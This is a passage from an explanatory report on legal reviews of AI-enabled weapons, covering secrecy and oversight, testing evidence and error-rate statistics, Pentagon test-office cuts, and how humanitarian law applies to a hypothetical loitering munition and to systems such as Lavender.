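The first option is best when such a colleague exists, because it lets the reviewer answer the legal question while protecting the secret. It works only if the colleague understands what the reviewer needs to know. The reviewer would learn nothing about lorries, for example, from a statement that the training data is "adequate". If nobody can inspect the data, a limited approval is safer than an ordinary one with a note about missing evidence, since a commander may never see the note.

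### Who outside the programme can see the file

Only a handful of people may read a review within a secret programme, so it matters whether anyone independent can check it. The Pentagon's Inspector General, who investigates waste and misconduct, can examine classified programmes. But US law allows the Secretary of Defense to block an investigation that touches on certain sensitive matters, such as operational plans and intelligence, if the Secretary considers this necessary for national security. Congress must then be told, which makes blocking an investigation politically risky but does not give investigators access to the records.

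Congress has its own access to secret programmes under section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code, which requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees before it starts a special access programme and to report to them every year on existing ones. For the most sensitive programmes, the Secretary can limit details to each committee's chair and senior opposition member. The annual reports cover a programme's purpose, milestones and cost, so a committee member who wanted to know whether lawyers had examined an AI weapon would have to ask. The member would also need enough technical understanding to judge the answer, usually without being able to consult outside experts.

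These bodies can therefore check a suspicious programme more easily than they can routinely read legal reviews. Cyber weapons are a partial exception, because the Pentagon must report to Congress on their legal reviews. Top defence officials must also review some autonomous weapons, but those officials belong to the same department.

### How many states conduct reviews

The best available estimate, from the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, is that about 20 states review new weapons. The 2019 count that Buchan cites is only slightly lower. Both totals include the United States, which is not a party to the Protocol. If Israel, also not a party, belongs in them too, only about 18 of the Protocol's 175 parties, or roughly one in ten, are known to do what Article 36 requires.

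The true number could be higher, because these counts include only states known to conduct reviews, and a defence ministry may have a lawyer examine each purchase without announcing it. The number of states whose procedures can assess AI is probably lower. Israel is listed on the basis of a general statement, and a state can qualify with a committee that has never examined a machine-learning system.

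Even states with established procedures disclose little about individual reviews. The U.S. Department of Defense told the Stockholm institute that the Army and Navy keep permanent files of their legal opinions, but that the Pentagon generally does not publish them because they are confidential legal advice, form part of internal deliberations, and may contain trade secrets or classified information. The Pentagon was much more open about its procedures, quoting its rules at length and saying that it intended to make its answers public in the interests of transparency.

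### What states have promised to share

International commitments follow the same division between procedures and results. The non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, launched by the United States, names legal reviews as one way for states to ensure that they use military AI lawfully. States that endorse it also undertake to release appropriate information about how they implement the declaration. Each state decides what is appropriate, so it could comply by publishing a short description of its review office.

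A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has taken a similar approach. The 2024 summit's Blueprint for Action refers to legal reviews, as Goussac and Liivoja note in their Lieber Institute article. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a declaration that encourages them to share information about national oversight where this is consistent with their security. The United States and China did not endorse it. The security exception is reasonable, but it allows a government to withhold almost anything.

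The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the talks' expert group concluded that states could choose how to conduct reviews. It added that voluntarily exchanging best practices could be useful, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

The convention's November 2026 Review Conference could have led to something firmer. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters midway through the conference. Løvold reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support, but the convention works by consensus and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling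 whether it would be binding.

The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should have legal force, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The conference has so far created no binding duty to disclose reviews, and any state can block one. The talks are still useful because governments can describe their methods there, as some already do.

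### Can states be trusted to judge themselves in secret?

A sceptic would say that none of this amounts to independent control. The government that wants the weapon employs the reviewer and decides whether anyone else may read the opinion. Outsiders cannot tell whether a review was careful or a formality, or learn how often reviewers reject a system. Some states saw the problem when they drafted the Protocol in the 1970s and proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons. The proposal attracted little support, and Article 36 left the task to each state.

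Governments reply that disclosure would expose their capabilities, and this argument is particularly strong for AI. A thorough review of a recognition model records the conditions in which it fails, so an enemy who read that tyres on a tank confuse the software could put tyres on its tanks. Publishing the approved conditions of use could be almost as harmful, because they might reveal that a drone cannot operate lawfully in fog or near a certain type of vehicle. Lawyers might also write less frankly if they expected their opinions to become public.

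These reasons justify protecting test results and operating limits, but not every part of a review. A government can often explain its legal reasoning without revealing how a weapon performs. The Pentagon did so with expanding bullets, which flatten when they hit the body. Its public manual on the law of war describes a 2013 review that found no general customary ban on them, and gives some of the reasons. Critics can therefore read that reasoning and dispute it. A state could also publish how much certainty it requires before a system treats a person as a lawful target, without saying which of its systems meet the standard.

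Publishing the procedure would expose even less. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states share how they conduct reviews, at what points in a system's life, and against which standards, while keeping the results secret. The Air Force instruction shows that this can be useful, because anyone can read it and object to its vague deadline for secret weapons without revealing anything about a particular weapon to an enemy. But readers cannot tell from the instruction whether the Air Force follows it, or whether reviewers get the information they need.

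A ministry could ease the first of these doubts by publishing yearly totals of the systems its lawyers reviewed, rejected and cleared only with restrictions. A small state that buys two weapons a year might reveal too much this way, but the United States could combine dozens of systems in one figure. The totals would need careful interpretation, because a low rejection rate could mean either that reviewers approve everything or that early legal advice led engineers to fix or abandon bad designs.

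Reviewers from different countries can test the quality of their reviews more directly by comparing them. Besides describing national practice, participants in the expert meetings that began in Sydney could give several review teams the same file on an invented drone, with realistic test results, and compare their conclusions. If one team approved the drone for use in towns and another restricted it to open sea, they could investigate why they disagreed without revealing a real weapon. Allies that buy the same system could exchange actual reviews under their existing secrecy agreements. Air Force lawyers may already draw on another country's review, provided that they reach their own conclusion.

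None of these measures would apply to a programme whose existence is secret. The most realistic safeguard for such a programme is a second reviewer who has full access but works outside it and does not report to its manager. Pentagon lawyers often seek agreement from colleagues in other offices, so the practice is familiar. Security officials would resist making it compulsory for secret AI weapons, because it would add another person to the short list of those with access. But where that list can include a private contractor's engineers, it can probably include one more lawyer.

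## Gathering test evidence that a lawyer can use

A reviewer with full access to a programme still has to find out how the system behaves. Most of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, the trials and analysis that show how the system performs, whether engineers built it as specified and whether it suits its purpose. Engineers plan many of these tests around the technical specification, so they may not measure what the reviewer needs to know, such as how often a drone picks the wrong target where the army plans to use it. The reviewer should read the draft test plan before testing starts, because adding a question then costs far less than repeating a trial.

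US reviewers can build on the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how the armed forces should test AI-enabled and autonomous systems, both before fielding and in service. It took effect on 9 December 2024, and the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed no changes to it as of July 2026. The manual is for testers and programme managers, and its criteria are whether a system is effective, suits its users, survives attack and damages its target. None of these is a legal standard, but the manual requires programmes to produce much of what a lawyer needs. It also covers special access programmes, so secrecy alone does not excuse a programme from testing.

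The manual has a large gap, however. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, such as images marked "tank" or "lorry". It excludes generative AI, which includes large language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Pentagon intends to add both when test methods mature. Until then, a reviewer can use the manual for a drone's recognition model, but a reviewer of a language model that ranks buildings for attack must first agree on a test method with the engineers. In May 2026 the Department of War was also still writing a guidebook on the early testing of autonomous systems.

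### What to ask the engineers

Five requests cover most of what a reviewer needs:

- The intended use, in enough detail to test. "Attacks armoured vehicles" is too vague. The reviewer needs to know the terrain, the weather, how long the drone searches before it strikes, and which civilian vehicles are likely to be nearby.
- The training data. The reviewer should ask where the images came from, who labelled them, how many a computer generated, and what they leave out. A model that has seen few tractors may not recognise one.
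- Error rates for each type of target and each setting, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a model misidentifies 1% of lorries and half of all tractors, a test on 980 lorries and 20 tractors will still give a score of 98%.
- Behaviour under deception or after a loss of communications. Engineers should be able to explain what the drone does when the enemy disguises a vehicle, or when jamming cuts the link to its operator. It might return, circle or carry on with the attack.
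- Results with real operators. The developer's own engineers know the system's quirks, so their results say little about how a tired soldier will use it after a short course.

The Department of Defense manual requires two documents that answer some of these questions. A model card records what a model is for, how well it performed in different conditions, and what its limits are. A data card does the same for a dataset, including how people collected and labelled it. The reviewer still needs to find out who wrote both documents and whether anyone independent checked them.

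An error rate also depends on the data used to measure it. The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers use training data to teach the model and validation data to adjust it. They share a third set, the test data, with the government's testers so that both sides measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth, independent set to themselves. It shares no examples with the others, resembles the planned operation, and includes unfamiliar and faulty inputs. A good score on the first three sets may mean only that the developers have fitted the model to examples they could see. If a supplier advertises 97% accuracy, the reviewer should ask which set the figure comes from.

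The reviewer should also ask for test results from the version of the model that will go into service, running on the hardware it will use. Training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, and compressing a model to run on a drone's small processor can change how it performs. Results from a large computer in the developer's office are therefore only indirect evidence of how the model will perform on the drone.

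None of this helps if the company refuses to hand over the information, a problem Goussac and Liivoja identified. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for securing the developer's datasets and trained models, along with the rights to use them. It also has test organisations help write these terms into the purchasing contract. Lawyers should see the draft contract too, because the government has much less bargaining power after it signs.

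### What each kind of test can show

In a simulation, the software flies a virtual drone through computer-generated scenes. Engineers can run it thousands of times and create situations that would be rare or dangerous in reality, such as a school bus turning into the target area seconds before impact. They can also test how the software responds when a sensor fails. But the results depend on how closely the simulation matches reality. If simulated mud does not look like real mud in the drone's camera images, more runs will only repeat the same error. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires testers to check how accurately a simulation represents the system and its surroundings before they rely on it.

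In field trials, the real drone flies over real vehicles, usually on a military range, and is exposed to dust, vibration and glare that a programmer may not have thought to simulate. Trials are slow and expensive, and a range has no civilian traffic unless someone brings it in. One of their best uses is to check the simulation. If trials and simulation produce similar error rates in desert and in light rain, engineers have some reason to trust the simulation's results for heavy rain, but less reason to trust them for a town.

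Adversarial testing looks for ways to make the system fail. A test team might paint a lorry to resemble a missile launcher, jam the drone's link, or tamper with a copy of its training data. It might also query the model repeatedly to find its weaknesses. A good team should be the first to find tricks like the tyres that hid tanks from friendly sensors in the symposium scenario. These tests can prove that a weakness exists, but they do not yield a failure rate, because the team picks attacks that are likely to succeed. An unsuccessful attack also does not prove that a more inventive enemy would fail.

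In operational testing, ordinary troops use the complete system in realistic conditions. This matters because good results for a component may not carry over to the whole. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers also assess whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and react in time to prevent harm.

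For a decision-support system, operational testing is probably the most valuable of the four methods. A laboratory test can show how many of the software's suggestions are wrong, but not how many of those errors an analyst would catch with a queue of 50 suggestions and a commander waiting. Testers could mix known errors into the queue, count how many the analysts approve, then double the workload and count again. The reviewer could use the results to justify a limit on how many suggestions each analyst handles. The main weakness of operational testing is that people who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than they would in a war.

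### Illustration: how many flawless trials are enough?

A drone that chooses the wrong target 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without an error. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many flawless trials would make luck an unlikely explanation.

If the drone fails with probability p in each trial, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. When the trials are independent of one another, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% need a run of successes so long that a drone with a failure rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

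0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is about 298.1. The testers therefore need 299 trials with no failures. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they replace 0.99 with 0.999 and need 2,995 trials. Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed. Similarly, dividing three by the number of flawless trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so 30 flawless flights rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

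The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this drone is safe. The procedure works only if the testers fix the number of trials beforehand, since a team that keeps flying until it gets 299 trials in a row without a failure will eventually get them, even with a poor drone. To allow for a single failure and still make the same claim about a 1% failure rate, they have to plan for 473 trials.

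Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A drone that flies past the same tank 299 times on one sunny afternoon has in effect been tested in one situation, and the trials won't reveal any weakness in fog. The reviewer may also want the 1% figure to hold separately in desert, farmland, snow and fog, which would take 1,196 trials without a failure. Testers may have to repeat some of these after an update to the model. Few programmes could carry out that many flights with live munitions. To demonstrate low failure rates, testers have to combine a modest number of flights with simulation and recorded images, and the reviewer has to judge how well these represent real conditions.

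The engineers and the reviewing lawyer also need to agree on what counts as a failure. An engineer may count a drone that finds no target and lands safely as a failure because it did not complete its mission. The lawyer would treat that result as harmless and is concerned with failures such as a hit on an ambulance. A single "reliability" figure that combines both kinds of failure is of little use in a legal review.

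### Illustration: one recogniser in two places

Now suppose that a recogniser finds 90% of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. It watches 1,000 vehicles on a road near the front, where 50 are military, and then 1,000 vehicles in a town to the rear, where only five are. On average, it will produce these results:

| | Road near the front | Town to the rear |
|---|---|---|
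| Military vehicles present | 50 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 950 | 995 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 45 | 4.5 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 19 | 19.9 |
| Alerts that are right | 70% | 18% |
| All vehicles classified correctly | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Near the front, 45 of 64 alerts are right. In the town, more than four in five alerts are for civilian vehicles, although the software and both of its error rates are the same. This is because the town has so many more civilian vehicles than military ones that the 2% of civilian vehicles the software wrongly flags outnumber the real targets.

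The Department of Defense manual defines the terms testers use for these measures. Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, here 90%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which falls from 70% to 18% in the town. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, and it rises slightly in the town even though the alerts become much less reliable. A recogniser that never flagged anything would have an even higher accuracy there, 99.5%. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise "98% accuracy" for software whose alerts are mostly wrong.

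An error rate means little unless the reviewer knows where the system will be used. To estimate precision, the reviewer needs the expected mix of traffic, which is more likely to come from intelligence staff than from the engineers. That mix can change during a campaign. If the enemy withdraws its tanks from a district, a smaller share of alerts there will be correct, even if the software is unchanged. The 2% error rate may also change, for instance at harvest time, when the roads fill with farm machinery that was rare in the model's training data.

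An operator who trained near the front will have learned that most alerts are right and may trust them too much in the town. Testers should therefore include realistic numbers of civilian vehicles in their trials, because almost any recogniser will look precise on a range with ten tanks and two lorries. The share of wrong alerts that is legally acceptable depends on whether the system prompts a closer look or fires.

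### Fewer people to check the tests

A lawyer who cannot judge a test plan alone needs independent advice. In the United States, one source is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The armed services' test agencies run most trials, while the office approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

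Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a different starting point of 126 authorised posts. The office also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, but it set up new units for cyber and space.

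The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing or been merged, and the Pentagon had cancelled others, so the staff cuts do not account for the whole drop. But the remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They also had less secure workspace for classified programmes, where outside checks are already scarce.

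The office may also miss AI projects that go through the "middle tier of acquisition", the Pentagon's fast track for buying weapons. In February 2026, only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on that track were on the oversight list, according to Military Times. The manual applies whichever route a programme takes, but if a programme is not on the list, the lawyer may have only the service's own testers to consult, and perhaps only the team that wants the weapon approved.

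The next budget could reduce the office's capacity further. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document, requests $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal year 2027, about two-thirds less than the $336.1 million enacted for 2026. Within that total, money for live-fire testing would fall by 90%, from $108.1 million to $11 million. Live-fire testing traditionally measures how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does, but under the manual it also covers attacks on AI, such as poisoned data and disguised targets. Congress sets the final figure, and it had not yet passed the year's defence authorisation act in early September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

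A Senate committee's draft of that act would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy that adapts, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office would struggle to do this additional work with a third of its present budget.

Outsiders have also lost access to past results. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office removed its public, unclassified annual reports from its website in the summer of 2026. Foreign buyers of American weapons could compare the seller's claims with those reports. A reviewer in a buying state now has more reason to ask for test results in the contract.

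### The Pentagon's case for faster testing

In his order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth described some of the office's work as redundant and not required by law, and argued that it slowed the delivery of good weapons to the troops. He expected to save about $300 million a year. Military Times quotes his wider argument from November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that soldiers did not have to fight with outdated equipment.

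This argument is especially strong for AI, because a recognition model that spends two years in testing may be obsolete by the time troops receive it. Troops who use a system early can also find faults that tests on a range would not reveal. CNAS adds that test safety rules should reflect the different risk to human life when a system has no crew, which would make testing more efficient.

GAO agrees that the Pentagon could test faster, but recommends a different way of doing it. Its December 2025 audit, *Weapon Systems Testing*, compared Pentagon policy with the practice of leading companies, which bring complex products to market quickly by repeatedly testing and improving them. These companies involve testers early and make heavy use of digital models of the product. The audit found that such practices were largely missing from the policies for the two purchasing routes that account for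 most weapons spending, one of which is the middle tier. The news site MeriTalk reported that the individual services' policies generally added little, and the test strategies of the programmes GAO examined had the same gaps.

GAO's 13 recommendations include giving testers a part in shaping purchasing strategies, testing in repeated rounds, and making formal agreements with the people who will use the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov. The Pentagon had addressed none of the 13 by 12 August 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

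The case for faster tests is therefore much stronger than the case for fewer independent testers. Companies that test in repeated rounds need testers throughout the project, while the Pentagon has cut the staff who could do this work across programmes. GAO found a greater risk of undetected faults. Hegseth's supporters can fairly point out that it did not find a fielded weapon with such a fault, but that is weak evidence of safety so soon after the cuts, especially with fewer people looking for faults.

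Hegseth's trade-off also leaves out civilians. Acquisition risk falls mainly on the budget and operational risk on the troops, but a recogniser that mistakes tractors for tanks endangers farmers, who gain nothing from its early delivery. A legal review is one of the few steps before fielding where someone has to consider civilians.

Some testing can speed up without losing this protection. The Department of Defense manual calls for as much automation as possible, and a computer could run a recogniser through 2,995 recorded scenes overnight. Collecting sufficiently varied and realistic scenes takes longer, but testers can start before the drone exists and reuse the collection for later models. The reviewer can also clear the drone for the desert first and extend the approval when the farmland results arrive.

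## Applying the legal rules to an AI weapon

Once reviewers have the test results, they can apply the law. According to Buchan, they first look for a rule that specifically prohibits or restricts the weapon. If they find none, they apply the general rules that govern all weapons.

Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It carries one explosive charge designed to pierce armour. The user marks a search area of up to 100 square kilometres, and the munition searches it for up to 30 minutes. The supplier offers three modes, for attacking armoured vehicles, pickup trucks or people. An operator can call off an attack by radio, but if jamming cuts the link, the munition carries on. If it finds nothing, it disarms its warhead and lands. Its software does not learn in service. The army expects to fight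 in desert and in farmland.

### Treaty bans on particular weapons

The first step depends on what the munition contains and which treaties the state has joined. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) confirms that the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any others. A drone that released nerve agent would be unlawful no matter how well it chose its targets.

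Two treaties also have rules on how a weapon finds its target or what happens if it finds none. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines bans mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them, which the ICRC describes as rudimentary autonomous weapons. If the army's munition landed with a live warhead and a sensor set to detect footsteps, a party to that treaty could probably not buy it. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions allows some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single object and has ways to destroy or deactivate itself. The army's munition has a single warhead and disarms it on landing, so it passes this step. The United States has joined neither treaty, so its reviewers might clear a version of the munition that most European reviewers would have to refuse.

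### Unnecessary suffering

International law also prohibits weapons that injure combatants more severely than any military purpose requires. Whether a weapon breaks this rule usually depends on its warhead, and warheads that injure through ordinary blast and metal fragments comply.

Software can still matter here. Buchan gives the example of an incendiary weapon, which no general rule bans. Because burning people may cause unnecessary suffering, a reviewer should allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack only unoccupied structures or vehicles. But a camera that recognises a tank from above cannot tell whether the crew is inside. If the supplier offered an incendiary warhead for this munition, the reviewer would have to refuse it or limit it to targets someone had confirmed were unoccupied.

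### Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

Customary law prohibits a weapon if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC wants reviewers to examine whether the programmed description of a target fits only military objectives, whether the sensors can detect the features in that description, whether the software responds to them reliably, and whether the weapon hits the target it selected.

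The ICRC also considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot "understand, predict or explain" its output, because using it would amount to firing blind. The ICRC expects complex swarms based on machine learning to fail this test, and it has similar concerns about models that keep learning after launch.

Read strictly, the demand for an explanation would rule out many modern recognition models, which goes further than the underlying rule. A commander can direct a weapon at military objectives if its behaviour is predictable in the place of use, even if nobody can explain each classification. An explanation is still valuable evidence, because without one the reviewer has less reason to expect good results in one place to hold in another. Its absence is therefore a reason to limit the weapon to narrow conditions more than to refuse it automatically. Buchan similarly says that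 if engineers cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, reviewers may limit it to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, and refuse it if such limits do not work.

Suppose the munition flew 600 independent test passes over civilian vehicles in the desert without mistaking one for a tank. Its error rate there is probably below 0.5%. In farmland, it mistook 8 of 200 tractors for tanks, or 4%. Since soldiers can direct it reliably in one of its two expected settings, many reviewers would not call it indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC's stricter standard requires that the weapon can comply with the law in *all* its normal or expected circumstances. The reviewer can satisfy that standard by removing farmland from the intended use.

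### Environmental damage and other rules

Article 35 of the Protocol prohibits weapons that their users intend or expect to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". The damage must meet all three criteria, and one small explosive charge would do far too little damage to meet them. That conclusion could change if the supplier added a mode for attacking oil tanks or chemical plants and the army planned to launch hundreds of munitions at them. Lesser damage to land or water still counts as civilian harm when a commander assesses proportionality.

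Goussac and Liivoja note that a reviewer may also have to consider human rights law if a state uses an AI system outside armed conflict. Approval for battlefield use would therefore not allow border police to use the munition against smugglers.

### The Martens clause

Under the Martens clause, which the Protocol repeats from older treaties, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in situations that no treaty addresses. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a separate test that a weapon must pass.

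Two judges of the International Court of Justice supported a separate duty in their dissents from its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. On their view, a reviewer would have to ask whether letting software select a person to kill is compatible with humanity, even if the software never made a mistake. Buchan accepts that such a duty would severely restrict autonomous weapons but finds that state practice does not support it. The United States, for example, told a UN meeting in 2015 that the clause is "not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon". Buchan prefers to use the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules.

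Buchan's reading is easier to apply, because a reviewer has no agreed way to measure public conscience. The clause can still matter where a rule is unclear, for instance about how much doubt an attacker may accept before treating someone as a fighter. In this review, the dispute could affect only the decision on the mode for attacking people, which the reviewer has other reasons to reject.

### Rules that usually fall to the commander

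A reviewer who finds no rule banning the munition could end the review here and leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander, who knows the battlefield better. This division of work suits a rifle, because a lawyer in a ministry cannot know whether children will be playing near a particular tank in three years' time.

Whoever launches an autonomous munition does not know which vehicle it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as starting when a person activates the weapon, and that person must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might carry out would be lawful. This reading is more workable than saying the attack starts only when the munition selects a vehicle, as some lawyers might, because by then nobody may be able to make a legal judgment. The commander also needs to know from the tests what the munition tends to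 mistake for a tank.

Buchan therefore describes the review as a two-sided, or "dyadic", process. The reviewer identifies where the weapon makes compliance harder and tells commanders what to check, and commanders apply the rules to the situation they face. Buchan suggests a checklist for the armed ground vehicle that becomes inaccurate at speed and in bad weather. Australian reviewers can similarly find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Goussac and Liivoja also want a robust review to identify the conditions for lawful use instead of giving a single yes or no.

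In Buchan's account, most of the information goes from the reviewer to the commander, but what the commander reports back is just as important. A unit that sees the munition dive at a tractor has learned something the testers may have missed. Buchan quotes participants at a 2023 expert meeting, who pointed out that users who know the conditions a weapon was reviewed for can also recognise when it needs another review.

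### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction gives a different answer for each of the munition's modes:

- Armoured vehicles are what the ICRC calls military objectives "by nature". A tank is very likely to remain a lawful target between launch and strike, and few civilian objects look like one in the desert.
- A pickup truck is a military objective only while it contributes to military action. If it carries soldiers at launch, it may be carrying a fleeing family 20 minutes later, and the camera would see the same truck.
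- A person may be a civilian, or a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. States do not even agree on the meaning of a white flag. According to research the ICRC cites, France and Belgium regard it as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as an offer to talk.

The reviewer should reject the last two modes because nothing in the munition's design lets it tell these cases apart. No treaty expressly requires reviewers to reject such modes in every autonomous weapon. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to agree in a future treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict targets to military objectives by nature. Until states adopt these rules, another state's reviewer could accept a more capable version of the munition.

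The munition raises a proportionality concern because it searches for tanks and takes no account of bystanders. It would attack a tank beside a farmhouse just as it would attack one in an empty valley. The reviewer cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage for attacks nobody has planned yet, but can require commanders to choose search areas without civilians. Commanders also have to assess the advantage of each strike separately unless the strikes are part of a single operation. The ICRC gives the example of loitering munitions that attack radars in an operation against an air-defence system. Their users may consider what each strike contributes to the whole operation.

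Precautions include calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The operator cannot do this once jamming has cut the link, so the reviewer should require the munition to abandon its search at that point. An enemy could then defeat it with a jammer, which is a real drawback, but civilians can enter an area that was empty at launch. The ICRC accepts that people cannot always supervise a weapon, but says that the weapon must then be able to destroy or neutralise itself. It also warns that this feature alone does not satisfy the duty to take precautions. The army might instead have to use a guided missile that a person can redirect, if doing so is feasible.

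### Why no treaty gives an acceptable error rate

The munition mistakes 4% of tractors for tanks, and no treaty specifies whether that rate is too high. Treaties can set failure rates for simpler functions. For example, the 1996 protocol on mines allows no more than one in a thousand remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to still work as a mine after 120 days. Engineers can test this without knowing who will come near the mines. But the chance of hitting the wrong vehicle depends on what is in the area, and what counts as excessive harm or a feasible precaution depends on the particular attack. Reviewers cannot set a limit for all states either, since Goussac and Liivoja stress that a national review applies existing standards and cannot create new ones.

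The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. A reviewer can partly translate this test into numbers. If the munition flies over 50 tractors before it finds a tank, and each tractor has an independent 4% chance of triggering a strike, the chance that it attacks a tractor is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%, so the user could clearly expect such a strike. If it meets two civilian vehicles in the desert, each with a 0.5% chance of triggering a strike, the chance is about 1%. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that meets the test, and the value of the target would probably affect their answer.

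Reviewers also compare the munition with the alternatives. The most useful comparison is with the weapon the army would otherwise use for the same task, because the rule on precautions may require commanders to choose the less harmful of the two.

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine only has to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. This is a sensible minimum, but it is incomplete. A soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has not necessarily broken the law, whereas an army that launches a munition with a known 4% error rate has foreseen the mistakes. Identical munitions also share weaknesses, so a hundred copies of the software might all mistake the same model of tractor for a tank, an error that a hundred crews would probably not all make.

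### The written outcome

The reviewer approves the munition with conditions:

- The army may use it against armoured vehicles in open desert, if the commander has current information that no civilians are in the search area.
- Before delivery, the supplier must change the software so that the munition abandons its search when the radio link fails.
- The supplier must disable the modes for trucks and people.
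- The army may not use it in farmland, but can apply again with test results from an improved model.

Full approval would have required good results everywhere the army planned to fight. If the army had wanted the munition only for farmland, the reviewer would have refused it.

### Could Lavender and Gospel pass a review?

The reviewer could make the munition safer by having the supplier change it. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel could both pass a review. Passing would give less assurance for these systems than for the munition, because much more depends on the people who use them.

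Lavender might pass a legal review because no treaty bans software that ranks names, and analysts are supposed to check each one. But intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024, in a report that Buchan cites, that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that pace, an analyst would check 180 names in an hour, about 18 of them wrong. The Israeli military replied that such systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful.

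This would be a failure of the review if the armed forces already planned to approve names in seconds but the reviewer assumed careful checks. If the pace increased later, the review may have been sound at first and then become outdated. Where's Daddy? is a simpler case, because its purpose is to find people at home, often in built-up areas. Buchan argues that a review must warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm, particularly when the target is a low-ranking fighter, and require a careful assessment of that harm before each attack.

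Defenders of legal reviews reply that conditions on use, training and monitoring are meant to close the gap between approval and practice. Assaad and Dorsey want similar measures, among them legal requirements that apply from the planning stage onwards. They also want operators to be trained in their legal responsibilities and able to override the software. They doubt engineers can build proportionality into the software, so in their view people have to provide that safeguard.

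Conditions on use probably help the most, because they can limit how many names an analyst handles in an hour and require a second source of evidence for each. They work only if commanders accept fewer targets. Training can teach analysts which mistakes to look for, but 20 seconds is still too short to find them. Monitoring can reveal that analysts have stopped rejecting names, but some strikes may already have taken place by then. Someone outside the targeting team needs the authority to suspend the system.

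These measures could prevent much of the harm when tired or hurried staff gradually stop checking, but they do far less when commanders know the checks have become a formality and want the extra targets anyway. A reviewer's conditions cannot restrain commanders who are prepared to ignore the law, and Assaad and Dorsey see the events in Gaza as part of "a broader failure to adhere to fundamental obligations".

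## Writing technical safeguards into the approval

The reviewer approved the loitering munition for use only in open desert and required it to abandon its search when the radio link fails. Commanders can follow the first condition themselves, but the second depends on software. Engineers have to turn it into a requirement that testers can check, and the reviewer has to make sure that the requirement means the same thing as the original condition.

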